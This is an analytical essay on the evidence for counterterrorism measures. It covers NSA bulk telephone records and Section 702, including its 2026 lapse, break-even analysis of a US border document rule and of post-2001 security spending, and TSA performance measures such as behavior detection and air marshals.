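The strongest case for the telephone records is the conviction of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his number and one in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab, a militant group. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case after the tip, and a court convicted Moalin and three others in 2013 of providing support to al-Shabaab. Moalin had sent $8,500, and prosecutors did not charge any of the four with planning an attack.

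The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already come up in other open investigations. The NSA was also watching a specific Somali number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for that number's calls without collecting everyone else's. But a single request might not have reached Moalin, because the connection was indirect, and the Board conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find him. Speed hardly mattered in this case, though, as the FBI waited two months after the tip before it began monitoring Moalin's calls, according to New America.

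The four men appealed, and in September 2020 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the bulk collection had broken the surveillance law and might have been unconstitutional. It upheld the convictions anyway because it found that the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges, who had read the classified file, added that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was inconsistent with it. The court was ruling on evidence in a criminal trial, not evaluating the program, and the file remains secret. But the ruling weakens the government's best example because it suggests that officials had overstated what the telephone records contributed to the case.

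### What started 225 investigations

Four cases chosen by officials cannot show how often surveillance supplies the first lead. New America therefore examined 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism since September 2001, all of them recruited by al-Qaeda or a similar group or inspired by its ideology. The researchers used court records and press reports to find what started each investigation.

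Most of the cases started with a traditional method, such as an informant or a tip from the community. The telephone records helped start at most 1.8% of the cases, or four people, the same number convicted in the Moalin case. Section 702 played a role in 4.4%, or about ten people, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3%, or about three.

For 62 people, or 28%, the researchers could not tell what had started the investigation. Court records might omit classified surveillance, so the true NSA share could be higher. The NSA's programs had a role in about 8% of all the cases if they started none of these 62 investigations, and 35% if they started all of them. The top of that range is unlikely, because investigators used an informant at some stage in 23 of the 62. The study also covers only people whom American prosecutors charged, so it provides little evidence about the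 41 foreign cases on the NSA's list.

### What the Oversight Board found in the classified files

Unlike New America, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI and the CIA. Its members also watched a demonstration of the telephone program and asked follow-up questions about particular cases. No more than three of the five members could belong to the same party. The Board let the intelligence agencies check the facts in its draft on effectiveness, but not the conclusions.

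The Board studied all 12 cases in which the telephone records had supposedly contributed to a success. It sorted them into seven categories of value, and a case could fall into more than one.

| What the telephone records did | Cases | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out a US link to a suspect or plot abroad | 5 | Some value, but no threat to the United States |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Limited value; the FBI had nearly all of it already |
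| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 | Did not help disrupt an attack |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 | Moalin, whom the FBI might have found anyway |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 | |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 | |

A majority of the Board concluded that the telephone records had never made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. It recommended ending the program on legal and privacy grounds and because its benefit was small.

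This is much stronger evidence than the absence of a published success, because the Board had access to the secret files and the agencies had every reason to show it their best cases. Its weakness is that the Board often asked whether the FBI *could* have obtained the same records through a targeted request, rather than whether it *would* have done so in time. The Board itself explained that the two might differ because investigators who are short of time may never look into a suspect's ordinary-seeming contact, whereas a bulk database shows that person's contacts automatically. In most of the seven cases where the program added details, though, this uncertainty does not arise, because the FBI did obtain the information independently.

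### The defense of the telephone records

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the program. Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the program, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy. But she wanted to modify it, and she saw value in a tool that helps investigators sort leads and confirm information from other sources.

Five of the 12 cases had that kind of value, since the records gave investigators reason to think that a foreign suspect had no contacts in the United States. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of such contacts the records would reveal. Suppose one foreign suspect in ten has an American contact. If the database would show nine in ten of these contacts, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a contact from 10% to about 1%. If it would show only three in ten, because the others use email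 or a telephone company outside the program, the chance falls only to about 7%. A search that finds nothing can save agents a great deal of work, but it should not be counted as a foiled attack.

Brand objected to judging a preventive program by whether it had already been key to stopping an attack. She thought its main benefit was immediate access to the data if another large plot arose. Some officials made the same point to the Board by comparing the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house has never burned.

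The mathematics of clean records partly supports Brand. The Board was judging about seven years in which the telephone records had not disrupted an attack. By the formula behind the rule of three, that record is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a program that would be decisive in up to 35% of years. The Board replied that the program had given no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the car bomb in Times Square. Three failures in three cases are also weak evidence, because they are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a success rate of up to 63%.

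But the insurance argument requires an estimate of how often bulk telephone records would be decisive in stopping a large plot, and neither Brand nor the officials supplied one. People can decide what to pay for fire insurance because insurers know roughly how often houses burn. Without a similar estimate, the same argument would justify any program that might someday help. Brand did want the government to formally reassess the program at regular intervals, including whether newer tools had reduced its benefit.

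Both sides also argued about September 11. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. Brand cited officials who thought that bulk records could have located him and helped prevent the attacks. The Board answered that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of all calls to and from it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The Board's argument that bulk records were not necessary is stronger. But the government never made the targeted request to telephone companies, and an agency that overlooks its existing powers might still have searched an existing database.

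### Fifteen reports from the successor program

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of an approved number. The NSA suspended the program in early 2019. The Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

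All fifteen reports count as output, but counting only those with unique information is a simple way to account for what the FBI would have known without the program. By that count, the program cost about $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information. The narrower program might have missed connections that the old database would have revealed, so these results cannot prove that bulk collection was useless, but they make it harder to believe that the first seven years were merely unlucky.

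### Why reviewers thought better of other programs

The Board judged Section 702 more favorably. Its separate July 2014 report described about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation. The Board also thought that individual court orders could not fully replace the program, which lets agencies follow new foreign targets quickly. It had found only one case in which the telephone records arguably identified an unknown suspect, so it was evidently willing to credit surveillance when the files supported it. But most of the 702 cases remain secret, so the public cannot check how advanced each plot was or what an individual order would have achieved.

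British evidence is more favorable to bulk collection itself. In 2016 David Anderson, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed their bulk powers, which included intercepting messages and collecting communications records. His team had security clearance and included a technical expert, an experienced investigator and a barrister. They studied about 60 cases, along with the underlying intelligence reports, and asked whether other methods could have achieved the same results. Anderson found a proven operational case for the three powers already in use and a distinct, though not yet proven, case for a fourth, hacking equipment in bulk. He also found that where alternatives existed, they were often slower, more dangerous, more intrusive or less effective.

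Anderson's review and the Board's telephone report used similar methods, so their different conclusions probably have more to do with the programs they examined and the standards they applied. Anderson covered several powers that the agencies used for many purposes, and he could count a method as useful if it was faster or safer than the alternatives. The Board looked for a changed outcome in terrorism cases and weighed the benefit against the loss of privacy, which Anderson's terms of reference did not ask him to do. The British agencies also supplied the case studies for his review. A collection of successes can show that a power sometimes helps, but not how often it helps or how many searches produce nothing useful.

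### The lapse of Section 702

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. A procedural vote to extend it had failed in the Senate on June 5 (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026), and the House had failed to pass a short-term extension on June 11 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

The arguments beforehand relied largely on outputs. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That figure shows how much the agencies use the program, but not what they would have learned without it. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702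 and the warrant dispute*. This 94% drop is a poor test of whether the searches prevent attacks, because attacks are too rare for a few years of data to reveal an effect, and the FBI may have given up its least useful searches first.

Collection has continued since the law expired, so the lapse is not a natural experiment either, at least so far. Court orders issued before the expiration remain in force, and companies still have to comply with them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), an article for The Intercept, gives the end date as March 17, 2027. A quiet autumn in 2026 would therefore not be evidence that the country can do without Section 702, nor would an attack be evidence that the lapse was a mistake.

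Supporters hope to restore the law before collection stops. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the law to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants a vote before the new Congress meets in January because he expects it to pass a very different version. Opponents want to require a warrant before the FBI searches for Americans' messages. Congress had not restored the law by early December 2026.

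If the orders run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Even then, a year without an attack would be very weak evidence of the program's value. The number of useful leads could be better evidence if the agencies record now how many come from Section 702 and how quickly. Some of that work may already have begun. According to the Congressional Research Service, a week before the lapse Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked for a list of the targets on whom the United States might lose intelligence, and of other ways to collect it. If the agencies compiled such a list, reviewers with security clearance could later check it against what happened, target by target.

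## A US border document rule: how much risk must a measure remove to pay for itself?

Officials deciding whether to adopt a new security measure can't look back at particular cases to see what it contributed, as the reviewers of NSA surveillance could. They usually know roughly what the measure will cost, but not how many attacks would happen without it or how many it would stop. In a break-even analysis, they start from the cost and calculate how much harm the measure must prevent for its benefits to equal that cost. They then judge whether the measure is likely to prevent that much.

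US Customs and Border Protection began using the method in 2005 because the White House budget office was looking harder at the costs and benefits of the agency's rules. RAND describes the change in its 2012 proceedings of a workshop on estimating the benefits of the agency's antiterrorism rules. One speaker recalled that few people had wanted a detailed analysis before then, because the general sense was that any rule that might prevent another September 11 was "worth it" at any price.

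### The rule and its cost

US citizens and some visitors from Canada, Mexico and Bermuda used to be able to enter the United States by land without a passport. In 2004 Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to plan a reliable way of checking their identity and citizenship. The resulting rule, the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, required nearly all of them to carry a passport or another approved document, and took effect at land borders in 2009. While officials were still drafting the land rule, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated how much terrorism risk it would have to remove to pay for itself.

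They took their cost estimates from Industrial Economics, a consulting firm working for the border agency. The agency's preferred version of the rule, which exempted children under 16, would cost $360 million a year. That figure covers the documents travelers would buy, the value to them of the trips they would give up, and the government's spending on equipment and extra inspections. Estimates for other versions of the rule, and under other assumptions about future travel, ranged from $260 million to $520 million. None of these estimates included wider losses of trade with Canada and Mexico.

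### The formula

The expected yearly loss from terrorism is the damage from each possible attack multiplied by its yearly probability, added up over all the attacks. An attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss.

Let L be the expected yearly loss without the rule, M the expected yearly loss with it, and C the rule's yearly cost. The rule pays for itself if the loss it prevents is at least as large as its cost:

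L − M ≥ C

The share of the expected loss that the rule removes is R = (L − M)/L. Dividing both sides of the inequality by L gives R ≥ C/L. The smallest share that satisfies this is the critical risk reduction:

critical risk reduction = C/L = yearly cost / yearly expected loss without the measure

At a cost of $360 million, the rule would have to remove 6% of an expected loss of $6 billion to pay for itself, or 72% of an expected loss of $500 million. If the expected loss were below $360 million, the critical risk reduction would exceed 100%, and the rule could not pay for itself even if it ended terrorism.

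### Where the expected loss came from

LaTourrette and Willis estimated the expected loss with a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The company also sponsored the RAND center that produced the study. The model combines 37 kinds of attack, from a car bomb to a small nuclear weapon, with more than 3,000 possible targets. It estimates damage using physical models of explosions and other hazards. There have been too few attacks to calculate probabilities from past frequencies, so the company gets them from terrorism experts, whom it consults twice a year.

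In the model's standard estimate, terrorism in the United States kills an average of 450 people a year, injures about 8,350 and causes $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption. LaTourrette and Willis converted deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At $3 million per death, 450 deaths come to $1.35 billion. Adding the property and business losses and about $100 million for injuries brings the total to roughly $2.7 billion, so the rule would have to remove 13% of the risk to pay for itself. At $6 million per death, and with higher values for injuries, the expected loss is $5.2 billion and the required reduction is 7%.

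LaTourrette and Willis could not say how large the model's error might be, so they repeated the calculation with half and twice the expected loss.

| How the study valued deaths and injuries | Loss halved | Standard loss | Loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million per death, low values for injuries | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $6 million per death, higher values for injuries | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |

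They considered the top row too pessimistic about the rule, because that row's figures leave out pain and any value of life beyond a person's work. In the other rows, the rule has to remove 14% to 26% of the risk if the expected loss is half the standard estimate, and 3.5% to 6.6% if it is double.

The true loss could easily lie outside this range. Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) puts an American's historical chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million a year, or about 86 deaths a year in a country of 300 million. The insurance model's figure is five times as high, even though the model counts only people at work. If it overstates every kind of loss by the same factor, the rule would have to remove about 35% to 65% of the risk. But the historical average may be too low, because it can't include kinds of enormous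 attack that haven't happened yet. The model also leaves out government buildings and employees, and an attack's effects on the wider economy.

### Could a passport rule remove 13% of the risk?

With break-even analysis, officials don't have to estimate how many dollars of damage the rule will prevent, but someone still has to judge whether it will remove 13% of the risk. LaTourrette and Willis state that the method calculates what a rule needs to achieve but doesn't predict whether it will.

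The 13% is also harder to reach than it may sound, because it refers to all terrorism in the United States, including attacks by people who were born there or arrived by air. If attackers who would cross a land border with weak documents account for a quarter of the expected loss, the rule would have to eliminate about half of the loss they cause. If they account for only a tenth, the rule could not reach 13% even by stopping all of them. The study does not estimate their share, and without it a reader can hardly judge whether 13% is plausible.

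Agencies seldom publish such judgments. Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's reports and found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. One remedy is to ask experts in a structured way, but a participant in the RAND workshop warned that this can't help if the experts don't know. An expert on forgery might reasonably estimate how much harder the rule makes it to cross the border with false papers, but nobody has much basis for estimating how many terrorists would give up as a result.

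Workshop participants also suggested introducing rules in stages so that evaluators could compare places with and without them. The travel rule started at airports in 2006 and at land and sea borders in 2009, but three years would have been far too short a time for attack counts to show an effect. Covert tests could have measured how often inspectors missed false documents before and after the change, but not how many attackers would have used such documents.

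Officials can still use the calculation to decide easy cases. They don't need to know how well a measure works to reject it if it would have to remove 120% of the risk, and they need only fairly weak evidence to accept one that has to remove 0.01%. The border rule falls between these extremes, since it would have to remove 13%. That seems too much to expect from a document check if most of the danger comes from people already in the country.

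### Applying the same test to all the new spending

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, a civil engineer, applied break-even analysis to the whole increase in US homeland security spending after September 2001. They put its cost over the following decade at more than $1 trillion. *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), an earlier version of their paper, gives a total of $1,107 billion, made up of $690 billion in extra spending by governments and businesses and $417 billion in indirect costs. The indirect costs include $100 billion for time passengers lost in airport queues and $245 billion for lost economic output and consumer welfare. They excluded the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

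For the break-even calculation they used a much smaller cost, the extra $75 billion that federal, state and local governments spent in 2009. They calculated the benefit as a product:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × reduction in risk

The Department of Homeland Security sometimes calculated risk by adding scores it should have multiplied. It scored a target from 0 to 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and from 0 to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 out of 100.

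Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more alert public had cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending had cut it by another 45 percentage points. They asked how many attacks would justify the cost if each did $100 million in damage, which they considered a high estimate for something like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Dividing the $75 billion cost by 45% of $100 million gives 1,667 attacks a year.

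By their own formula, 1,667 is the number of attacks that would take place without the spending, but they describe it as the number that the spending would have to prevent, more than four a day. The spending would have to prevent 45% of them, which is 750, or about two a day. This number equals $75 billion divided by $100 million, so it does not depend on the assumed reduction. The table gives both numbers for attacks of different sizes.

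| Loss from each attack | Attacks that would have to occur without the spending | Attacks that the spending would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Times Square, had the bomb worked) | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion (upper estimate for London, 2005) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
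| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in Manhattan) | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

Even after the correction, the spending is not justified, since 750 such attacks a year is also far beyond anything on record. If security as a whole stopped 95% of 1,667 attacks, 83 would still succeed every year, and Americans would have noticed that many bombings of that size. Preventing small attacks could have justified the cost only if security stopped well over 99% of them.

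The insurance model gives a less lopsided result. Its $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion was the expected loss for 2006, when much of the new security was already in place. Mueller and Stewart assume that the new spending removed 45 of the 50 percentage points of risk that remained, or 90%. Without it, the loss would have been ten times as high, so the spending would have saved about $24 billion to $47 billion a year, between a third and two thirds of its cost. If the model's losses are doubled, the higher figure would exceed the cost. But if the spending removed only half of the remaining risk, it would have saved just 4 to 7 cents per dollar. The comparison is rough because it combines a 2006 model with 2009 spending. Mueller and Stewart are probably right that the increase as a whole cost more than it saved, but their most quoted number overstates how certain this is.

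They also cited insurance prices as evidence that the risk is low. In 2009 a typical business paid $9,541 a year to insure a $303 million property against terrorism. They infer from this that the yearly chance of attack is below one in 30,000. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism, so insurers can charge less than the full expected loss.

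A measure that breaks even may still be a poor use of money if the same sum could do more good elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart cite experts who estimated that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. Some parts of the spending may also be worthwhile even when the total is not. Mueller and Stewart thought that stronger cockpit doors might pay for themselves, but that air marshals would not.

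### Assumptions that the result can hide

Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, object that the Department of Homeland Security's break-even analyses depend on key assumptions the department does not state. They want the department to move toward benefit-cost analysis that states them.

In a second calculation, LaTourrette and Willis divide the border rule's annual cost by the loss from one kind of attack to find how many such attacks the rule must prevent each year to pay for itself. The result depends heavily on the loss assumed. They use a cost of $425 million, somewhat above the $360 million in their main analysis. The nuclear explosions in the insurance model cause an average loss of $42 billion, and they find that the rule would pay for itself by preventing one every 100 years. For the worst explosion in the model, at $625 billion,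 preventing one in about 1,470 years would be enough.

These targets are harder to meet than they sound, because a rule can prevent one nuclear explosion a century only if at least one a century would otherwise occur. If the true rate is one in 10,000 years, the rule fails the test in both cases, however well it works. The choice of scenario therefore largely determines how easy the test looks. For that reason, LaTourrette and Willis prefer total risk for a broad measure like the border rule and would keep single scenarios for measures aimed at one kind of attack.

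Participants in the RAND workshop defended break-even analysis by arguing that a full benefit-cost analysis needs the same information and only arranges it differently. When nobody knows the probability of an attack, a full analysis has to use a guess, while break-even analysis leaves the probability for the reader to consider. That is a good reason to keep the method, but it does not answer Farrow and Shapiro's complaint. An agency can publish a break-even figure with the expected loss behind it, the costs it left out and the share of attackers the measure could affect.

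### Attackers who adapt and measures that overlap

Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but some terrorists seem to have turned to kidnapping. Such displacement can make a break-even calculation based on a single scenario misleading. A calculation that covered only hijackings would count every one the detectors prevented and ignore the kidnappings. At the RAND workshop, the economist James Hammitt raised the same problem for borders. Making one route harder makes the others relatively more attractive, so a terrorist without a passport might cross where there is no border post.

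The formula for critical risk reduction can allow for displacement, because M is the expected loss from all attacks after attackers have adapted. If the rule prevented $500 million in losses from attacks by people using official crossings, but $200 million of that loss shifted elsewhere, the net saving of $300 million would not cover the rule's cost. The $200 million is hard to estimate, because experts who give probabilities for today's attacks are not estimating how terrorists would respond to a new rule.

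An agency can also credit several measures with averting the same loss. Suppose ten rules each cost $360 million a year. To break even, each would have to remove only 13% of an expected loss of $2.7 billion, which might seem feasible for each. Together, however, they would cost $3.6 billion, more than the whole loss. If the first rule removes 13%, about $2.35 billion of expected loss remains, and the second must remove 15% of that to break even. If nine rules each remove 13% of the loss left by the earlier ones, the tenth must remove almost half of what remains. An agency should therefore test each new rule against the loss that remains after existing measures, and test the whole set against the loss expected without any of them.

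### Rare and enormous attacks

Defenders of the spending can point to the bottom row of the table, where the new measures break even if they prevent one nuclear explosion in 67 years. The historical record does not rule out that possibility. About 55 years passed without nuclear terrorism between the first atomic bombs in 1945 and the start of the new spending in 2001. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 5%, and Mueller and Stewart's calculation requires only 3.3%. Ruling out 3.3% at the usual confidence level would take 90 years without nuclear terrorism.

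Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is that likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. This is convincing for guards at office buildings, who would be no help against a nuclear bomb, but less so for intelligence and border control, which may reduce the chance of both small and nuclear attacks. They also warn that people who focus on the worst imaginable outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and can then justify almost any expense.

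Expected loss may be the wrong measure for the worst attacks. By that measure, a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is the same as a certain loss of $100 million, although a country can recover much more easily from the smaller loss. LaTourrette and Willis accept that a government might reasonably pay to limit catastrophic or irreversible losses even when the expected saving is less than the cost. Officials who rely on this argument should say how much extra they are willing to pay, because without a limit it would justify any amount.

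### Fear, inconvenience and privacy

After September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and some died on the roads as a result. If a security measure reassures people enough to prevent this, the lives saved are part of its benefit. But security can also have the opposite effect. Mueller and Stewart count about 500 extra road deaths a year among travelers who drove to avoid the delays and expense of airport screening, and value this loss at $3.2 billion. Participants in the RAND workshop added that visible policing might make some people more anxious.

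Fear is hard to include in the formula because it does not change in proportion to the risk. A rule that removed 13% of the expected damage might leave public anxiety unchanged or reduce it by half. LaTourrette and Willis took their values for deaths and injuries from studies of workplaces and car accidents, but people may be willing to pay more to avoid terrorism because they dread it more. Using higher values would lower the critical risk reduction, though the workshop participants were unsure whether research supported doing so and doubted that it would matter much.

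Neither the border study nor the calculation for total spending includes the cost of lost privacy. LaTourrette and Willis count the trips that people would give up, but not any objection to having the government record who crosses the border and when. Leaving out such a cost makes a measure look better than it is. An analyst who can't estimate the cost can instead calculate how large it would have to be to outweigh the measure's other net benefits. If the border rule saved $500 million a year and cost $360 million, it would be worthwhile unless the public valued the lost privacy at more than $140 million a year. Officials can then debate that figure openly, much as the Oversight Board weighed privacy against the small benefit of the telephone records.

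### What US guidance says

The White House Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should analyze proposed regulations. The 2003 version calls for a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when important benefits or costs cannot be expressed in money. Agencies should calculate how small the unmeasured benefits, or how large the unmeasured costs, would have to be for the rule's net benefit to fall to zero. The Circular therefore covers both the border rule's uncertain benefits and its unpriced effect on privacy.

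In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced this version with a longer one, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024. It withdrew the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. Cordes (2026), who had reviewed a draft of the withdrawn version, calls the Circular a durable framework that has lasted through six presidential administrations. Circular A-4 governs regulations, but most of the $75 billion that Mueller and Stewart examined was direct spending. Circular A-94 gives the equivalent guidance for federal spending programs. Robinson noted in 2025 that the office had not withdrawn the 2023 revision of A-94, although it was similar to the revision of A-4.

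*A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, recommends that agencies first state the outcome they want as a reduction in risk. Publishing a rule's critical risk reduction could serve this purpose, because it would give later evaluators a definite standard for testing the rule.

Guidance of this kind has little effect if a government stops counting benefits. Shapiro recalls in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the first Trump administration gave agencies a budget for the costs of regulation and made them remove two rules for each new one, and that neither requirement took benefits into account. Under such a budget, a security rule that had to remove 1% of the risk to pay for itself would fare no better than an equally expensive one that had to remove 90%.

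## US airport security: counting activity and testing results

An agency that runs a security measure should find out how much risk it removes. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens airline passengers, has had 25 years to do so. Rahmanan (2026) writes in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* that the TSA has screened millions of passengers and confiscated thousands of weapons, and that there has been no second September 11. The screenings are an output, the confiscations are an intermediate result that should lead to the outcome but may not, and the absence of another attack is the outcome.

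### What the department publishes

DHS issues a yearly performance report, with targets and results, and a financial report that describes each agency's achievements. The latest performance report covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The table's figure for arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement comes from that report, as cited in FedScoop's *ICE credits technology, data-sharing for exceeding arrest goals* (2026). Most of the other figures come from DHS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The gun count comes from a TSA press release, which Punjab Outlook reprinted as *TSA highlights a banner year of record passenger volumes*. The cargo figure comes from an older GAO audit that the trade publication HSToday described.

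| Measure | Result | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers screened | Over 900 million in a year | Output | Whether screeners would catch an attacker |
| Waiting times at checkpoints | Better than TSA's standards | Output | Whether speed came at the expense of careful searches |
| Immigration arrests of people with convictions or pending charges | 167,651 | Output | Whether those people would have done further harm |
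| Travelers with an approved form of identification | 93% | Intermediate result | Whether an attacker would lack one |
| Guns stopped at checkpoints | 6,678 in 2024 | Intermediate result | How many guns got through |
| Cargo inspections that found full compliance | 84% of nearly 5,000 | Intermediate result | Whether the rules keep bombs off aircraft |
| Illegal border crossings | Down 93% from May 2024 to May 2025 | Outcome | What caused the fall |
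| Ransomware recovery costs avoided | $1.4 billion | Estimated outcome | What victims would have lost without the program |

The number of guns stopped is the number that passengers carried multiplied by the share that screeners caught. If screeners caught 90%, passengers carried about 7,400 guns and got 740 through. If screeners caught 30%, passengers carried about 22,300 and got 15,600 through. An evaluator cannot determine from the count alone which of these is closer to the truth.

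Only the ransomware figure includes an explicit counterfactual. DHS sent more than 800 warnings to organizations whose computers showed early signs of an attack, so it is claiming up to $1.75 million in savings per warning. Whether that is reasonable depends on what share of the intrusions would have become full attacks, which DHS does not report. TSA cost $7.1 billion in the year, or just under $8 per passenger screened, and the financial report does not estimate how many attacks the agency prevented.

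DHS's *FY 2020-2022 Annual Performance Report* (2021) explains that program managers propose the measures and supply the figures, and that an independent team checks a small number of them each year. These checks can catch errors in a passenger count, but they don't test whether passenger counts indicate anything about risk. For border security, Congress has tried to choose the measures itself by requiring 43 specific metrics. According to HSToday, DHS's 2023 report covered 40 of them, and 19 of those differed from the definitions in the law.

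### Behavior detection officers

From fiscal year 2007 to 2013, TSA spent about $900 million on a program whose officers watched passengers for behavior that might reveal a dangerous person. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the program had 3,000 officers. GAO concluded in 2010 that TSA had introduced the program without validating its scientific basis and without measures of its performance.

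GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses, which together covered more than 400 studies of whether people can recognize deception from behavior. People's accuracy was the same as or slightly better than chance, at 54%.

Accuracy of 54% is nearly useless for finding rare attackers. If officers judge 54% of attackers and 54% of innocent passengers correctly, they flag 54% of attackers and 46% of innocent passengers, a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. If one passenger in 10 million is an attacker, being flagged raises the chance that a passenger is an attacker to only 1.17 in 10 million. Raising it to one in 100 would require a likelihood ratio of about 100,000.

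TSA's officers stopped far fewer than half of all passengers, so they must have applied a stricter standard than the participants in the studies. The studies also tested how well people detect lies, which is a different task from detecting someone carrying a bomb. They remove the main reason to expect the program to work, but they don't measure how well it worked.

DHS attempted a direct test in an April 2011 validation study. GAO found that flaws in the study's methods limited its usefulness, and that the rates at which officers referred passengers for extra screening varied enough to cast doubt on the indicators they used. A 2008 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found no compelling evidence that observers can use remotely observed signs of fear or nervousness in real operations, according to a GAO passage quoted in Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral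 Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate* (2013).

None of the arrests that followed referrals were related to terrorism, according to Skift's *TSA Is Wasting $200 Million on Behavioral Techniques For Security, GAO Says*. This is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds, since even perfect officers would have made no terrorism arrests if no terrorists walked past them. But it means a validation study can measure little except how well officers detect other offenses, and skill at spotting nervous drug smugglers may not carry over to terrorists who stay calm.

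GAO recommended in 2013 that TSA limit spending on the behavior detection program until it had scientific evidence for the indicators. TSA later produced a revised list of 36 indicators and 178 supporting sources. The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* reports that GAO accepted three of the sources as valid evidence. Those three supported eight indicators, and the other 28 had no valid evidence. TSA has since eliminated the separate job of behavior detection officer and moved the staff into ordinary screening.

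### Federal air marshals

Air marshals are armed officers who travel on selected flights. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) describes their task as promoting confidence in civil aviation by protecting aircraft, airports, passengers and crews. Confidence is an odd goal for a security program, because it can rise even when passengers are no safer.

The usual defense of the marshals is that they deter hijackers, and deterrence leaves no record. A December 2015 article in Police Magazine correctly argued that counting arrests is therefore the wrong way to judge them, but it offered no better test. It relied on the word of senior officials who received secret briefings, and it called a planned review by the department's inspector general a waste of money. The NSA's 54 cases give outsiders good reason to want such a review.

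In 2017 GAO urged TSA to evaluate the cost and effectiveness of its countermeasures systematically. At the time, TSA had no measure of how well air marshals deterred attackers, and it chose which flights they would cover only partly on the basis of risk. A former air marshal writing for HSToday quotes GAO's finding that the air marshal service had relied on the "intuitive, qualitative perceptions" of 30 experts within TSA.

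Mueller and Stewart made the best-known estimate of the air marshals' value in 2008. Their main assumptions, according to Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), were that hardened cockpit doors reduce the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year and that marshals reduce it by 1.67% for $900 million a year. The Star Tribune's *America's sky police should be asked to stand down* gives the resulting cost per life saved as $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals.

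Those figures imply that hijackers would otherwise kill about 300 people a year, roughly equivalent to one attack on the scale of September 11 every ten years. If the marshals prevent 1.67% of those deaths, they save five lives a year, and their annual cost of $900 million works out to $180 million per life saved.

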